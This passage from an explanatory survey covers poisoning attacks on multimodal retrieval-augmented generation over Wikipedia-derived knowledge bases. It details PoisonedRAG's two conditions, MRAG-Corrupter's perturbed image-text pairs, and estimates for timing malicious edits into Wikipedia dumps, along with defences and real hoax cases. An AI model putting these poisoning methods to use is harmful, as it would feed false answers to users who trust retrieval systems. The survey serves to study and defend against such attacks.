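# Poisoning attacks on retrieval-augmented generation over images and text from Wikipedia-style knowledge bases

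## How retrieval over images and text works, and what poisoning it means

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) retrieves material from an external collection, called the knowledge base, and gives it to a language model to use in answering a question. Each item in the knowledge base, usually an image with its text, is called an entry. RAG became popular because a model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it can answer from training alone, goes out of date and covers rare subjects poorly. The first systems searched only text. Multimodal systems also search images, so a user can photograph a building or a bird and ask for a fact that the photograph does not show.

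Researchers usually build the knowledge bases for such systems from Wikipedia or the open web, so outsiders may have some influence over their contents. Poisoning a knowledge base means planting or altering entries so that the system gives a wrong answer. Since 2024, security researchers have tested how few poisoned entries this takes, first with text and then with images.

These systems depend heavily on what they retrieve. *Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2023) presents 221,000 question-answer pairs about plant and animal species and landmarks. PaLI, a large vision-language model from Google, answered 13.0% of the test questions correctly without retrieval. On the single-step questions, a system always given the right evidence from Wikipedia reached 87.0%, while one that had to find the evidence through an automatic image search reached 48.8%. This dependence also makes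 the model vulnerable if it retrieves a false entry instead of the right one.

### One question, step by step

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?*, use a photograph x of the Dominus Flevit Church in Jerusalem and a user's question t about the year it was built. The answer is 1955, which the picture doesn't show.

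The system first turns both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent images or text so that similar items lie close together. Many systems get their embeddings from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images (f below) and one for text (g). Training on captioned pictures moves the embeddings of each picture and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart, so the system can compare a photograph with a sentence directly.

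The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some retrievers skip the division by the embeddings' lengths and use the dot product a · b, so the length of an embedding also affects the score. This gives an attacker another way to raise the score. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks on RAG systems and found dot-product retrieval easier to poison than cosine retrieval, especially when the attacker knew the retriever's parameters.

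The retriever is the component that ranks entries. It gives every entry i in the knowledge base D a score s(i) and passes on the k best, the top-k:

R = the k entries in D with the largest s(i)

Chen and colleagues take their score from *Open-domain Visual Entity Recognition* (2023), which compares everything with everything. If entry i holds an image Iᵢ and a text Tᵢ, then

s(i) = w₁ sim(f(x), f(Iᵢ)) + w₂ sim(g(t), g(Tᵢ)) + w₃ sim(f(x), g(Tᵢ)) + w₄ sim(g(t), f(Iᵢ))

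where training sets the four weights. For ranking, Tᵢ is only the title of the Wikipedia article; the body of the article matters later, when a model reads it. For the church, the retriever searches 100,000 articles and keeps five. With millions of entries an exhaustive comparison becomes slow, and *Open-domain Visual Entity Recognition* relies on an approximate search library instead.

Some systems add a reranker, a second component that looks again at what the retriever returned. In the design that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Spa-VLM*, describe, the retriever picks k₁ entries by picture alone. The reranker then blends the photograph and the question into one fused embedding h(x, t), compares it with the text of each of those entries, and keeps the best k₂:

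s′(i) = sim(h(x, t), g(Tᵢ)), for i in R

Here, g is the reranker's own text encoder. The reranker can drop an entry that was retrieved because of its image if the entry's text has little to do with the question, which is why Yu and colleagues say the reranker offers some defense.

Last comes the generator G, the language or vision-language model that writes the answer from the photograph, the question and the surviving entries R′:

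answer = G(x, t, R′)

Chen and colleagues' system has no reranker. One of their generators reads the first 20 passages of each of the five articles, and it answered 18.2% of their human-written questions correctly. The retriever identified the right subject only 22.2% of the time. When the generator was given the right subject, it answered 45.6% correctly. Even on clean data, the genuine entry is often missing from the top of the list, which may make it easier for a planted entry to rank highly.

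### Ways of searching

The four-part score is one design among several, and the design decides what an attacker has to forge.

Image-to-image search compares the user's photograph with stored photographs and ignores text until later:

s(i) = sim(f(x), f(Iᵢ))

The wording of a false text cannot raise its place in this ranking. Yu and colleagues tried existing text-only attacks on such a system, and 0% succeeded.

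Text-to-image search serves users who type a question and attach no picture. The retriever matches the question directly against stored images in the shared embedding space:

s(i) = sim(g(t), f(Iᵢ))

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, test this design alongside search over automatic captions. In the caption design a vision-language model C first writes a caption for every stored image, and the retriever then compares text with text:

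s(i) = sim(g(t), g(C(Iᵢ)))

An outsider who plants an image in that system can influence its caption only through what the picture shows.

Fused search treats the query and the entry alike as image-text pairs. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, write it as

s(i) = sim(h(x, t), h(Iᵢ, Tᵢ))

with h now an encoder that accepts both at once. A simpler variant computes the picture similarity and the text similarity separately and adds them with weights. Either way an entry needs both halves to do well. Some retrievers handle several of these jobs: *UniIR* (2023) trains a single model that follows a written instruction about what kind of item to look for.

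### The collections

Five public collections supply most of the knowledge bases and test questions in this field. The questions in the two older ones are text only. A typical question in *WebQA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) asks at which of two festivals you can see a castle in the background, and the system must find photographs of both as evidence. *MultiModalQA* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2021) starts from Wikipedia tables and adds images from the cells or the pages they link to, along with paragraphs from existing question sets. Of its 29,918 questions, 35.7% require the system to combine tables, text or images.

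The other three attach a photograph to the question. *Open-domain Visual Entity Recognition* introduced OVEN, where the task is only to name the Wikipedia entity in the picture. Chen and colleagues built InfoSeek on OVEN. It has 8,900 questions written by people and 1.35 million generated from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of structured facts. The questions in Encyclopedic-VQA, by Mensink and colleagues, use phrases like "this monastery" instead of the name, so that the system has to recognise the building.

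| Collection | What an entry holds | Origin | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | A text snippet, or an image with a description | Wikimedia Commons images crawled through Bing; Wikipedia text | About 900,000 entries in the full setting; 390,000 images |
| MultiModalQA | A table, a paragraph or an image | English Wikipedia; tables from a January 2020 copy | 57,713 images |
| OVEN | An entity's name and description, with its first infobox image if it has one | English Wikipedia, October 2022 | 6,063,945 entities, of which 2,032,340 have an image |
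| InfoSeek | An article and its infobox image | Wikipedia | 100,000 articles |
| Encyclopedic-VQA | A full article with its images | English Wikipedia, August 2022 | 2 million articles |

Liu and colleagues count 481,782 image-text pairs in their InfoSeek knowledge base, while Yu and colleagues use one of 100,000 entries, so poisoned entries in two attacks "on InfoSeek" may have had to outrank different numbers of other entries. The versions with 2 million and 100,000 articles are still used, for instance in *WikiCLIP* (2026), a method for recognising entities in photographs.

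All of these knowledge bases are frozen copies. Researchers attack them by adding poisoned entries to their own copy, so their results don't show whether an edit to the live encyclopedia would survive long enough to reach such a copy.

### PoisonedRAG and the two conditions

The multimodal attacks descend from an attack on text-only systems. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, presented it as the first to corrupt the knowledge base of a RAG system, and the work reached print as Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), *PoisonedRAG*, at the USENIX Security Symposium. Their attacker picks M target queries and a wrong target answer for each. For the question of who runs OpenAI, the target answer might be Tim Cook. The attacker may add N poisoned texts per query, and wants the set Γ of all these texts that makes the following as large as possible:

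(1/M) Σⱼ 1[ G(tⱼ, R(tⱼ, D ∪ Γ)) = aⱼ ]

tⱼ is the j-th target query, aⱼ is its target answer, and R(tⱼ, D ∪ Γ) is the top-k results from the knowledge base D with the poisoned texts Γ added. The bracket equals 1 when the generator gives the target answer and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the share of target queries on which the attack works.

Nobody can solve this problem directly without access to the generator, so Zou and colleagues split it into two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the poisoned text's embedding must be close enough to the question's to enter the top-k, since a text outside R never reaches the generator. Once retrieved, the text must also lead the generator to the target answer. To make this testable, Zou and colleagues define the generation condition as the generator giving the target answer when the poisoned text is its only context. They reason that a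 text that produces the target answer alone is more likely to do so alongside other texts.

They call both conditions necessary. Strictly, only the retrieval condition is, because at least one poisoned text has to be retrieved. The generation condition tests each text alone, and several texts that fail it might still succeed together. A text that meets it can also fail when it is retrieved alongside four truthful passages. The generation condition is still a good working rule, and later attacks on images use it as one.

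The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would rank very high but give the generator no information. Zou and colleagues therefore build each poisoned text from one part that secures the ranking and another that states the false fact. Without access to the retriever, they use the question's own wording as the first part, since nothing resembles the question more closely. With access, they adjust the first part numerically to raise its similarity score.

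Their comparisons show why both parts matter. They used 100 target queries from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, against 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia, with N = 5 and k = 5. The full attack without access to the retriever produced the target answer 97% of the time. Poisoned texts that contained only the question took every place in the top five but succeeded 3% of the time. Text optimised only to steer the generator was never retrieved and succeeded 2% of the time. The false passage without its ranking part succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, a second set of questions, the false passage alone was retrieved almost every time and succeeded on every query, so the ranking part is not always needed.

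The 97% success rate with five poisoned texts among millions was measured with k also set to five, so the poisoned texts could fill the generator's entire context. When Zou and colleagues raised k above the number of poisoned texts, the generator also received genuine passages and the success rate fell. Genuine passages reduced success more sharply in a retest by Zhang and colleagues. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, they first measured 62% on Natural Questions and attributed the gap to the different language model, since the original, PaLM 2, is no longer available. When they added more passages containing the correct answer to the knowledge base, success fell to 11% after a medium expansion and to 3% after a large one.

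Making the knowledge base larger does not by itself offer such protection. In a case study with 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages, about eight times as many, Zou and colleagues' attack still reached a 95% success rate on the same questions. Nearly all of the extra passages are about other topics and never compete for the top five, whereas a handful of true passages close to the question can weaken the attack. Later attackers have adapted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that uses only one poisoned text per query and tries to make that text effective on its own. A variant of this method still succeeded half the time on Zhang and colleagues' medium expansion.

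### The same conditions with a picture attached

Liu and colleagues carried both conditions over to image-text pairs. The generation condition hardly changes, because in most of these attacks it is still the text that states the false fact. The retrieval condition changes a good deal, and an invented example shows how. Suppose a fused system weighs picture and text equally:

s(i) = ½ · (image similarity) + ½ · (text similarity)

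A user sends the photograph of the church with the question about its date, and three entries compete for a single place.

| Entry | Image similarity | Text similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine article with its own picture | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| False text with an unrelated picture | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| The same false text with a matching picture | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.875 |

The false text matches the question more closely than the genuine article does because the attacker wrote it with this question in mind. It still ranks below the article when paired with the wrong picture, but ranks well above it when paired with a picture of the church.

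Which entry ranks first depends on how the system weights pictures and text. If the picture has weight w and the text 1 − w, the genuine entry scores 0.60 + 0.20w and the false text with the unrelated picture scores 0.90 − 0.70w. These scores are equal at w = ⅓. Below that, the false text wins even with the wrong picture, and the system is nearly as easy to attack as a text-only one. At w = 1, the search compares only images, so the wording has no effect. The false entry with the matching picture beats the genuine one at every weight because it scores higher on both picture and text.

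A matching picture is not hard to find. Zhang and colleagues observe that images and texts in these knowledge bases often correspond only loosely, so an attacker can choose an image and then work on the text alone, much as in PoisonedRAG. Even if the poisoned entry scores high enough to be retrieved, the generator may still not use the false date in its answer.

### Neighbouring attacks

Poisoning training data is the older threat. The attacker adds bad examples to the data a model learns from, which corrupts the model's weights. Zou and colleagues point out that this is difficult when a RAG system uses a retriever or language model from a company such as Google or Meta, because the attacker would have to compromise that company's training. Poisoning a knowledge base does not change the weights. A planted entry can take effect as soon as the system indexes it, and deleting the entry ends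 the effect.

Altering the user's own image is also different from poisoning a knowledge base. Researchers have known for years that small changes to a picture's pixels, called perturbations, can make a model misread it, but the attacker then needs control over what the user submits. Zhang and colleagues exclude changes to the query for this reason and class them with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. In knowledge-base poisoning, the user submits an ordinary photograph and an honest question. Some poisoning attacks also use perturbations, but apply them to the stored image.

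A planted entry might also carry a command to the model instead of a false fact, which is called prompt injection. Zou and colleagues include it as a baseline, and it reached 62% on Natural Questions. They argue that commands are easier to detect than plausible misinformation.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker has white-box access to a component if they know its internal parameters, and black-box access if they don't. Papers use these terms loosely. In PoisonedRAG, "white-box" refers only to the retriever, and in both the white-box and black-box settings the attacker can neither read the knowledge base nor query the generator. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction but call the settings full access and restricted access. Yu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the parameters of the retriever and the reranker, while Liang and colleagues assume one who knows nothing about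 the retriever, the captioner, the generator or the generator's instructions.

An attacker can plausibly have white-box access to a retriever, because many systems use a public one. Zou and colleagues give the example of NVIDIA's ChatRTX, whose default retriever anyone can download. The other argument for assuming this access is Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows its design.

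A black-box attack may still assume that the attacker knows the target query in advance. All seven targeted attacks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark require this. The assumption is plausible for a typed question about a public figure but much less so for a photograph, since no two visitors take quite the same picture of a church. Yu and colleagues accept that the attacker cannot predict the user's image and work from a set of similar ones.

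### How researchers count success

Retrieval attack success rate (ASR-R) measures how often the retriever returns poisoned entries, but papers calculate it differently. Zou and colleagues report precision, the share of the top k results that are poisoned, and recall, the share of the N poisoned texts that reach the top k. When k and N are both five, the two are equal, so four poisoned texts in the top five give 0.8 for each. Liang and colleagues set k to 1 and plant one image per query, so their ASR-R is the share of queries for which the system returns that image.

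Answer success (ASR-G) measures how often the generator gives the target answer. Liang and colleagues give the generator the poisoned image directly and report a separate end-to-end rate, which counts the cases where retrieval and generation both succeed. The success rate in PoisonedRAG is end-to-end because the generator uses whatever the retriever found.

Papers also differ in how they decide whether an answer matches the target. Zou and colleagues check whether the target answer appears anywhere in the output, which would count "it is not Tim Cook" as a success when the target is "Tim Cook". When they read the answers themselves, they found similar success rates in most cases, though the rate for GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%. Zhang and colleagues, like Liang and colleagues, use a language model as the judge. An attack can also do harm without producing the target answer. In the retest of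 PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, the system gave the target answer 62% of the time and the correct answer 27% of the time, and most of the remaining answers were probably wrong in some other way.

An attack's end-to-end success rate can't be calculated from its retrieval and generation rates alone. Suppose that k is 1, that the retriever returns the poisoned entry for 80 of 100 queries, and that the generator gives the target answer for 70 of the 100 when it receives that entry directly. The full attack could succeed on anywhere from 50 to 70 queries, depending on how many queries fail at both steps. If the failures were independent, it would succeed on 56. With a larger k, the generator also receives genuine entries, and the number can drop below 50.

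## Can false entries reach a knowledge base through Wikipedia?

Experiments on knowledge-base poisoning usually begin with the false entry already in the collection. To get a false entry into a collection built from Wikipedia, an outsider first has to edit a public page or upload a picture. The edit or picture must still be there when someone copies the site, and the software that turns the copy into entries must keep it.

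### Review before and after an edit

Most Wikipedia edits appear as soon as the editor saves them, but an automatic filter called AbuseFilter can act first. *Provide AbuseFilter condition for revertrisk threshold*, a ticket on Wikimedia's engineering task tracker, Phabricator, covers a condition based on an edit's revert-risk score, which is a machine-learning model's estimate of the chance that other editors will undo the edit. The model does not handle new pages, but new articles stay out of search engines for 90 days unless another editor has reviewed them against Wikipedia's core content policies, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*.

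Volunteers catch much of what the filter lets through. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined Wikipedia edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and measured how long the reverted ones had lasted. On English Wikipedia, editors undid half of these within five minutes and 90% within a day, but about 32% lasted more than an hour. The researchers identified reversions by standard phrases in editors' comments and assumed that the edit just before was the bad one, which understates how long the bad edit lasted if it was older. The figures also exclude false claims that nobody noticed.

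### From the live site to the index

Carlini and colleagues explain that Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site and instead offers dumps, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia. Companies can also get the content through Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, which has three interfaces (APIs) that let a company's software request articles. The route determines how quickly a false edit reaches a knowledge base and how quickly its correction follows.

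| Route | What the reuser gets | When a correction arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Dump | The source text of every page, once a month | With the next dump the reuser loads |
| Snapshot API | Articles in bulk, on a schedule the reuser sets | At the next refresh |
| On-demand API | The latest version of one article | When the reuser requests the article again |
| Realtime API | Every change as it happens | Automatically, as another change |

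A live feed passes on vandalism and its correction almost immediately. A dump misses most of the vandalism that volunteers catch quickly, but any vandalism it does contain stays until whoever uses the dump loads a newer copy. Researchers' benchmark collections are never refreshed, so a false entry in one of them would be permanent.

Wikimedia Enterprise also supplies warning signs with each article, including the revert-risk score, the search-engine flag on new articles and counts of tags such as "citation needed". In its published example, the revert-risk model gives a revision a 74% chance of being reverted. The reuser must decide whether to take that version or wait for the next one. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* stresses that the signals are not filters or judgements of good and bad edits, so they protect only reusers who act on them. Reusers also can't rely on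 a fixed waiting time, because how long bad revisions last is "highly variable" and depends on the language edition and its editors, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Some of the content that came through the Realtime feed was vandalized*.

The software that builds the entries then discards much of each page. OVEN, for example, keeps only the first picture in an article's infobox, the summary panel at the top. A false picture would enter that collection only if it were the first in the infobox, where every reader could see it.

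In most experiments, the attacker adds false entries and leaves the genuine one in place to compete with them. Editing an existing Wikipedia article changes the genuine entry itself, so the true version may be missing from the collection. A successful edit could therefore do more damage than the experiments suggest. Adding a separate entry is harder. In a collection with one entry per article, the attacker would have to create a second article on the same subject, and editors would probably delete or merge it.

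### The 6.5% estimate

Carlini and colleagues studied how often a malicious edit could get into a Wikipedia dump. They were concerned with training data, since many language models learn from these dumps. An edit made at a random time would rarely get in, because editors usually revert vandalism quickly. The researchers therefore assumed an attacker who can roughly predict when the dump process will copy a given article.

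Such an edit can fail in two ways. It can come after the process has already copied the article, or it can come so early that an editor reverts it first. If D is the set of articles, the estimated share of successful edits is

A = (1/|D|) Σᵢ bᵢ (1 − rᵢ)

where bᵢ is 1 if the edit to article i comes before the copy and 0 if it comes after, and rᵢ is the probability that an editor reverts it before the copy. Nobody outside Wikimedia knows the exact copying times, so the researchers worked with a range for each article. They used the earliest time in the range to decide whether an edit came too late and the latest time to calculate the risk of reversion. Both choices lower the result. With the reversion times from their 18 months of data, the highest value of A was 0.065, or 6.5%.

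The 6.5% figure is an average chance of success per article, about 1 in 15. It does not mean that anyone has poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia, or that one attacker could do so. Carlini and colleagues say that limits on editing speed and bans on internet addresses would probably keep a real attacker below it. They also chose the most favourable timing with hindsight, which raises the estimate, but counted only one attempt per article, which lowers it.

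The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other language editions and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They attribute the higher figures mainly to more predictable dumps, since smaller editions take less time to copy. The same limits on editing apply to these editions, and the researchers consider the large figures unlikely in practice.

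### Safeguards for the dumps

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place for much longer. Using an average review time of 2.5 hours and a 24-hour copying period, they calculated that this would protect 89.5% of articles:

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.895

This calculation assumes that the attacker does not use other accounts to restore the edit. It also uses an average, although a tenth of reversions in the data took more than a day.

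The other proposal was to delay each dump and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Lengthening the review window from five minutes to one day would raise the share of vandalism that is reverted from 50% to 90%. Neither proposal helps with a false claim that reviewers accept as true.

The researchers told Wikimedia about the problem before they published, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of its dump system, apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* gives the aims as guaranteed service levels and the retirement of the old export. In January 2026, Wikimedia decided to publish the new files and drop the mid-month dumps, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). English Wikipedia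 previously had two dumps a month, so a short-lived edit now has fewer chances to be included in one.

The new export draws on an internal table of current page versions, which Wikimedia updates daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. Carlini and colleagues measured the old process, in which several jobs worked through the articles for nearly a day. The figure for the new files might therefore be higher or lower than their 6.5%, and someone would have to measure it. None of these tickets mentions poisoning, a random order or a delay for review.

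The new files come with SHA-256 checksums, described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*. A checksum is a short fingerprint that lets a reuser confirm that a download matches the file Wikimedia published, but it will still match if the published file contained vandalism.

The old process also still exists, although the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now lists the old XML dumps as deprecated and recommends the new export. In the January discussion, a volunteer pointed out that the new system had no equivalent of pages-articles, a file of current articles that several tools rely on. The reply was that Wikimedia had no plan to remove the file from the old system.

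### What the estimate means for retrieval

Someone who poisons training data can often choose among many articles, because very few bad examples can be enough. Carlini and colleagues cite attacks that worked with 0.001% of the data, so a 6.5% chance per article of getting an edit into a dump is more than such an attacker needs. Someone attacking a retrieval system usually wants to change the answer to a particular question. That requires an entry about the right subject, so the attacker has roughly a 6.5% chance of getting the chosen edit into a dump.

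Attacks that need several entries could be much harder. Zou and colleagues used five poisoned texts per question. If each text needed its own article and the five attempts were independent, the chance that all five reached the same dump would be about one in a million. If the collection splits articles into passages, one edited article might supply several of the texts, and the chance would stay near 6.5%. Poisoned text that reaches the dump must still satisfy the retrieval and generation conditions.

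### Pictures and Wikimedia Commons

The estimate doesn't carry over to pictures. The dumps contain the source text of pages, which refers to pictures by file name, and an older version of *Wikimedia Downloads* stated that no image dumps were available. Someone building a multimodal knowledge base therefore has to fetch the pictures separately, perhaps weeks or months after the text. Whether a false picture gets in depends on what is on the site when the pictures are fetched, and Carlini and colleagues did not study this for Wikipedia.

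Most of these pictures come from Wikimedia Commons, a shared repository of more than 140 million images, recordings and videos. Users upload files directly, and volunteers can nominate unsuitable ones for deletion afterwards. The rules quoted in Science in Poland's *Expert warns Russian content on Wikimedia Commons could influence AI* require a file to have a free licence and educational value, whatever its source. They do not guarantee that a caption is accurate. A picture reaches a collection like OVEN only if a Wikipedia editor also chooses it for an infobox. WebQA took its images from Commons through a search engine, so a picture could enter without appearing in an article.

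Carlini and colleagues studied a related problem in image collections from the wider web. Many of these collections are lists of image addresses, and the picture at an address can change after the list is made. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a large set of captioned pictures. Expired domains are a danger for a knowledge base crawled from the open web, but not for Commons files, which Wikimedia hosts on its own servers.

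Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a checksum for every image and rejecting any download that doesn't match. Six of the datasets they studied adopted this method. It protects against later substitution but also discards many good images. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. Many of the rest had probably only been resized or re-encoded.

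### False claims that got through

The clearest recent case began on August 12, 2026, when an editor changed the Wikipedia article on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to say that he had died that day. tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died* reconstructs what followed from the article's edit history. A volunteer reverted the change after about 41 minutes, but Google had already picked up the false date and displayed it in the information panel beside search results. About two hours after the reversion, a user posted a screenshot of the panel. Later that day, *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead* (McNeal, 2026) reported that the date was gone from the panel. Wikipedia restricted editing of the page to accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits.

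In this case, a false edit reached an automated system and apparently remained there after being corrected on Wikipedia. But the panel came from Google's database of facts, and no language model wrote it, so the case doesn't show whether a retriever would have ranked the false version highly or a generator would have repeated it.

The evidence that planted pages change AI answers is stronger for pages outside encyclopedias. In BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), a reporter described publishing a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, which ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating within 24 hours. The ranking was on the reporter's own website, where no outside editors could remove it, and it probably had no genuine page to compete with. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), coordinated Reddit posts got the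 false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI summary, even though that claim had genuine pages to compete with.

Propaganda can last longer than a hoax because editors may accept it as a source. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin news. In March 2025, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reported 1,907 links to these sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, including 922 on Russian Wikipedia and 133 on English Wikipedia. Material that stays on a page for months will be in every dump made during that time, so the 6.5% estimate, which is for edits that are soon reverted, is of little use here. But a sentence that cites an unreliable site may still be true, and the counts don't show why editors added the links. DFRLab also found chatbots repeating the network's claims, but it did not trace these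 answers to Wikipedia. The chatbots could have found the sites directly.

The evidence for a flow of Russian state material into Wikimedia Commons is thinner. It comes from an interview that Żabiński, a Polish disinformation expert, gave to the news agency PAP. He searched Commons for "annexation of Crimea" and said that more than 40 of the 51 results came from the Russian president's website or a pro-Russian broadcaster in Sevastopol. Spider's Web's *Rosja zalewa Wikipedię. Potop kłamstw i dezinformacji* (2026) relies on the same interview, and neither it nor Science in Poland names an underlying study. Wikimedia Polska saw no grounds for calling this coordinated interference. It said the results were mainly due to licensing, because the Russian president's website releases some of its photographs under a free licence.

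One search on one subject can't prove that there is a campaign, but the imbalance could still affect retrieval. If most of the available pictures of an event come from one government, the retriever will tend to return that government's pictures and captions. This differs from a poisoned entry with a target answer because the pictures Żabiński described show real events, such as the signing of the treaty that incorporated Crimea into Russia. The complaint is about which events they show and how the captions present them.

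Some propagandists apparently plan to bypass Wikipedia's editors. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions, for a network of Wikipedia-style sites intended to shape how people and AI chatbots understand political issues. A knowledge base crawled from the open web might include such sites, but one limited to Wikipedia itself would not.

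None of these reports traces a language model's answer to a Wikipedia edit. They also contain no evidence that anyone tuned text to a particular retriever or perturbed an image. Żabiński suggested that Commons images could contain hidden instructions but presented no evidence that anyone has used them there. The hoaxes do show that a plain false statement may be enough without such methods.

Optimised entries might fare differently under review. Zou and colleagues' black-box texts begin with the user's question, which would look odd in an encyclopedia article, but a perturbed picture could look normal to a volunteer reviewer. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their own safeguards, which is that they depend on someone recognising a malicious change.

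### Why researchers don't test the live site

Liu et al., Yu et al., and Liang et al. tested their multimodal attacks on copies of the collections, not on a live encyclopedia. Carlini et al. considered inserting malicious edits into Wikipedia and timing the response, which would have been more accurate than the method they used. They made no edits because they considered it unethical to harm the volunteers who maintain the site. Readers could also see the false claims before anyone removed them. Even after reverting an edit, a researcher could not recall it from every dump or search index that had already copied it, as the Altman case illustrates.

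Their passive approach could be extended to pictures without these risks. Wikipedia's edit history records when someone replaces an infobox image and when someone else restores the old one. Researchers could use it to measure how long unwanted pictures last and how many would end up in a collection downloaded on a given date. They would still miss unwanted pictures that nobody noticed.

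## MRAG-Corrupter: false image-text pairs among Wikipedia entries

In March 2025, Liu and colleagues posted Poisoned-MRAG, which they described as the first poisoning attack on multimodal RAG (MRAG), although another team had posted a comparable attack, MM-PoisonRAG, the month before. They later renamed it *MRAG-Corrupter*, the 2026 title that Liang and colleagues cite. With five false image-text pairs per target query in a collection of 481,782 pairs, the system gave the attacker's answer up to 98% of the time.

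MRAG-Corrupter follows the plan of PoisonedRAG and adds an image to each false text. Most of its novelty lies in where that image comes from.

### The optimisation problem

As in PoisonedRAG, the attacker tries to maximise the share of target queries that receive the target answer. Each query here consists of a photograph x and a question t, and the attacker adds image-text pairs instead of texts.

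This share is hard to improve directly. The usual way to tune an image is to make a tiny change, see whether the result improves, and continue in that direction if it does. But a tiny change usually doesn't affect the share, because an entry that moves from twelfth to tenth is still outside the top three.

Liu and colleagues therefore split the problem into PoisonedRAG's two conditions. A poisoned pair (I, T) meets the retrieval condition if it outscores the k-th best genuine entry:

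sim(h(x, t), h(I, T)) > sₖ

where h is the encoder that fuses a picture and a text, and sₖ is that genuine entry's score. A pair that passes this test either enters the top k or loses its place only to other poisoned pairs. The generation condition is unchanged, except that the generator's only evidence is now the pair.

As in PoisonedRAG, the text consists of the user's question followed by a false passage. The image mainly serves to get the pair retrieved.

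### Two ways to supply the picture

In the mismatched variant, which Liu and colleagues call "dirty-label", the attacker reuses the user's own photograph. No other picture could be closer to the query, and the attacker can choose it without knowing anything about the retriever. But the picture and the text may visibly disagree. If the user photographs a robin and asks what it is, and the target answer is "wren", the poisoned entry shows a robin above a text about wrens. A person or a program that compares the two could detect the mismatch.

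In the matched variant, called "clean-label" in the paper, the picture fits the false text. The attacker starts with a generated picture, in this example of a wren. A picture of a wren would normally rank below one of a robin for this query, so the attacker adds a perturbation that moves the picture's embedding but barely changes its appearance. Both terms come from research on training data, where a "clean-label" example is a poisoned one whose label still looks correct for its picture.

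If I₀ is the generated picture and δ the perturbation, the attacker minimises the loss

L(δ) = 1 − sim(h(x, t), h(I₀ + δ, T)), with every element of δ between −ε and ε

The loss reaches zero when the fused embedding of the poisoned pair points in the same direction as the query's. The text T stays fixed. At each step, the attacker computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would reduce the loss, and shifts the value slightly in that direction. If a value is then more than ε from its original, the attacker moves it back to that limit. Computing the direction of each shift requires the retriever's parameters, so the matched variant is a white-box attack on the retriever. The generator remains a black box in both variants.

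Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), a different team testing a defence, reproduced the matched variant in *DSPrompt* and measured the effect of the perturbation. They set ε to 16/255, which lets each colour value move by up to 16 of its 255 levels, or about 6%. They call this setting deliberately strong, since many attacks allow only half as much. The perturbation raised the average similarity between the poisoned pairs and their queries from 0.78 to 0.97. In the one example they illustrate, a question about who founded a building, the genuine candidates scored about 0.80. A matched pair may therefore score roughly the same as the genuine entries without the perturbation, but it scores far higher with it.

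| | Mismatched pair | Matched pair |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | The user's own photograph | A generated picture with a small perturbation |
| Do picture and text agree? | Often not | Yes |
| Knowledge of the retriever | None needed | Its parameters |
| Average answer success on InfoSeek | 98% | 90% |
| Retrieval success without the question in the text | 75% | 42% |

### The experiment

Liu and colleagues used the InfoSeek collection and a 335,135-pair version of OVEN. That version is about a sixth the size of the full set of OVEN entities with pictures, so the poisoned pairs competed with fewer others than they would there. The team took 50 target queries from each collection, injected five poisoned pairs per query, had the retriever return three entries, and tested eight vision-language models as generators.

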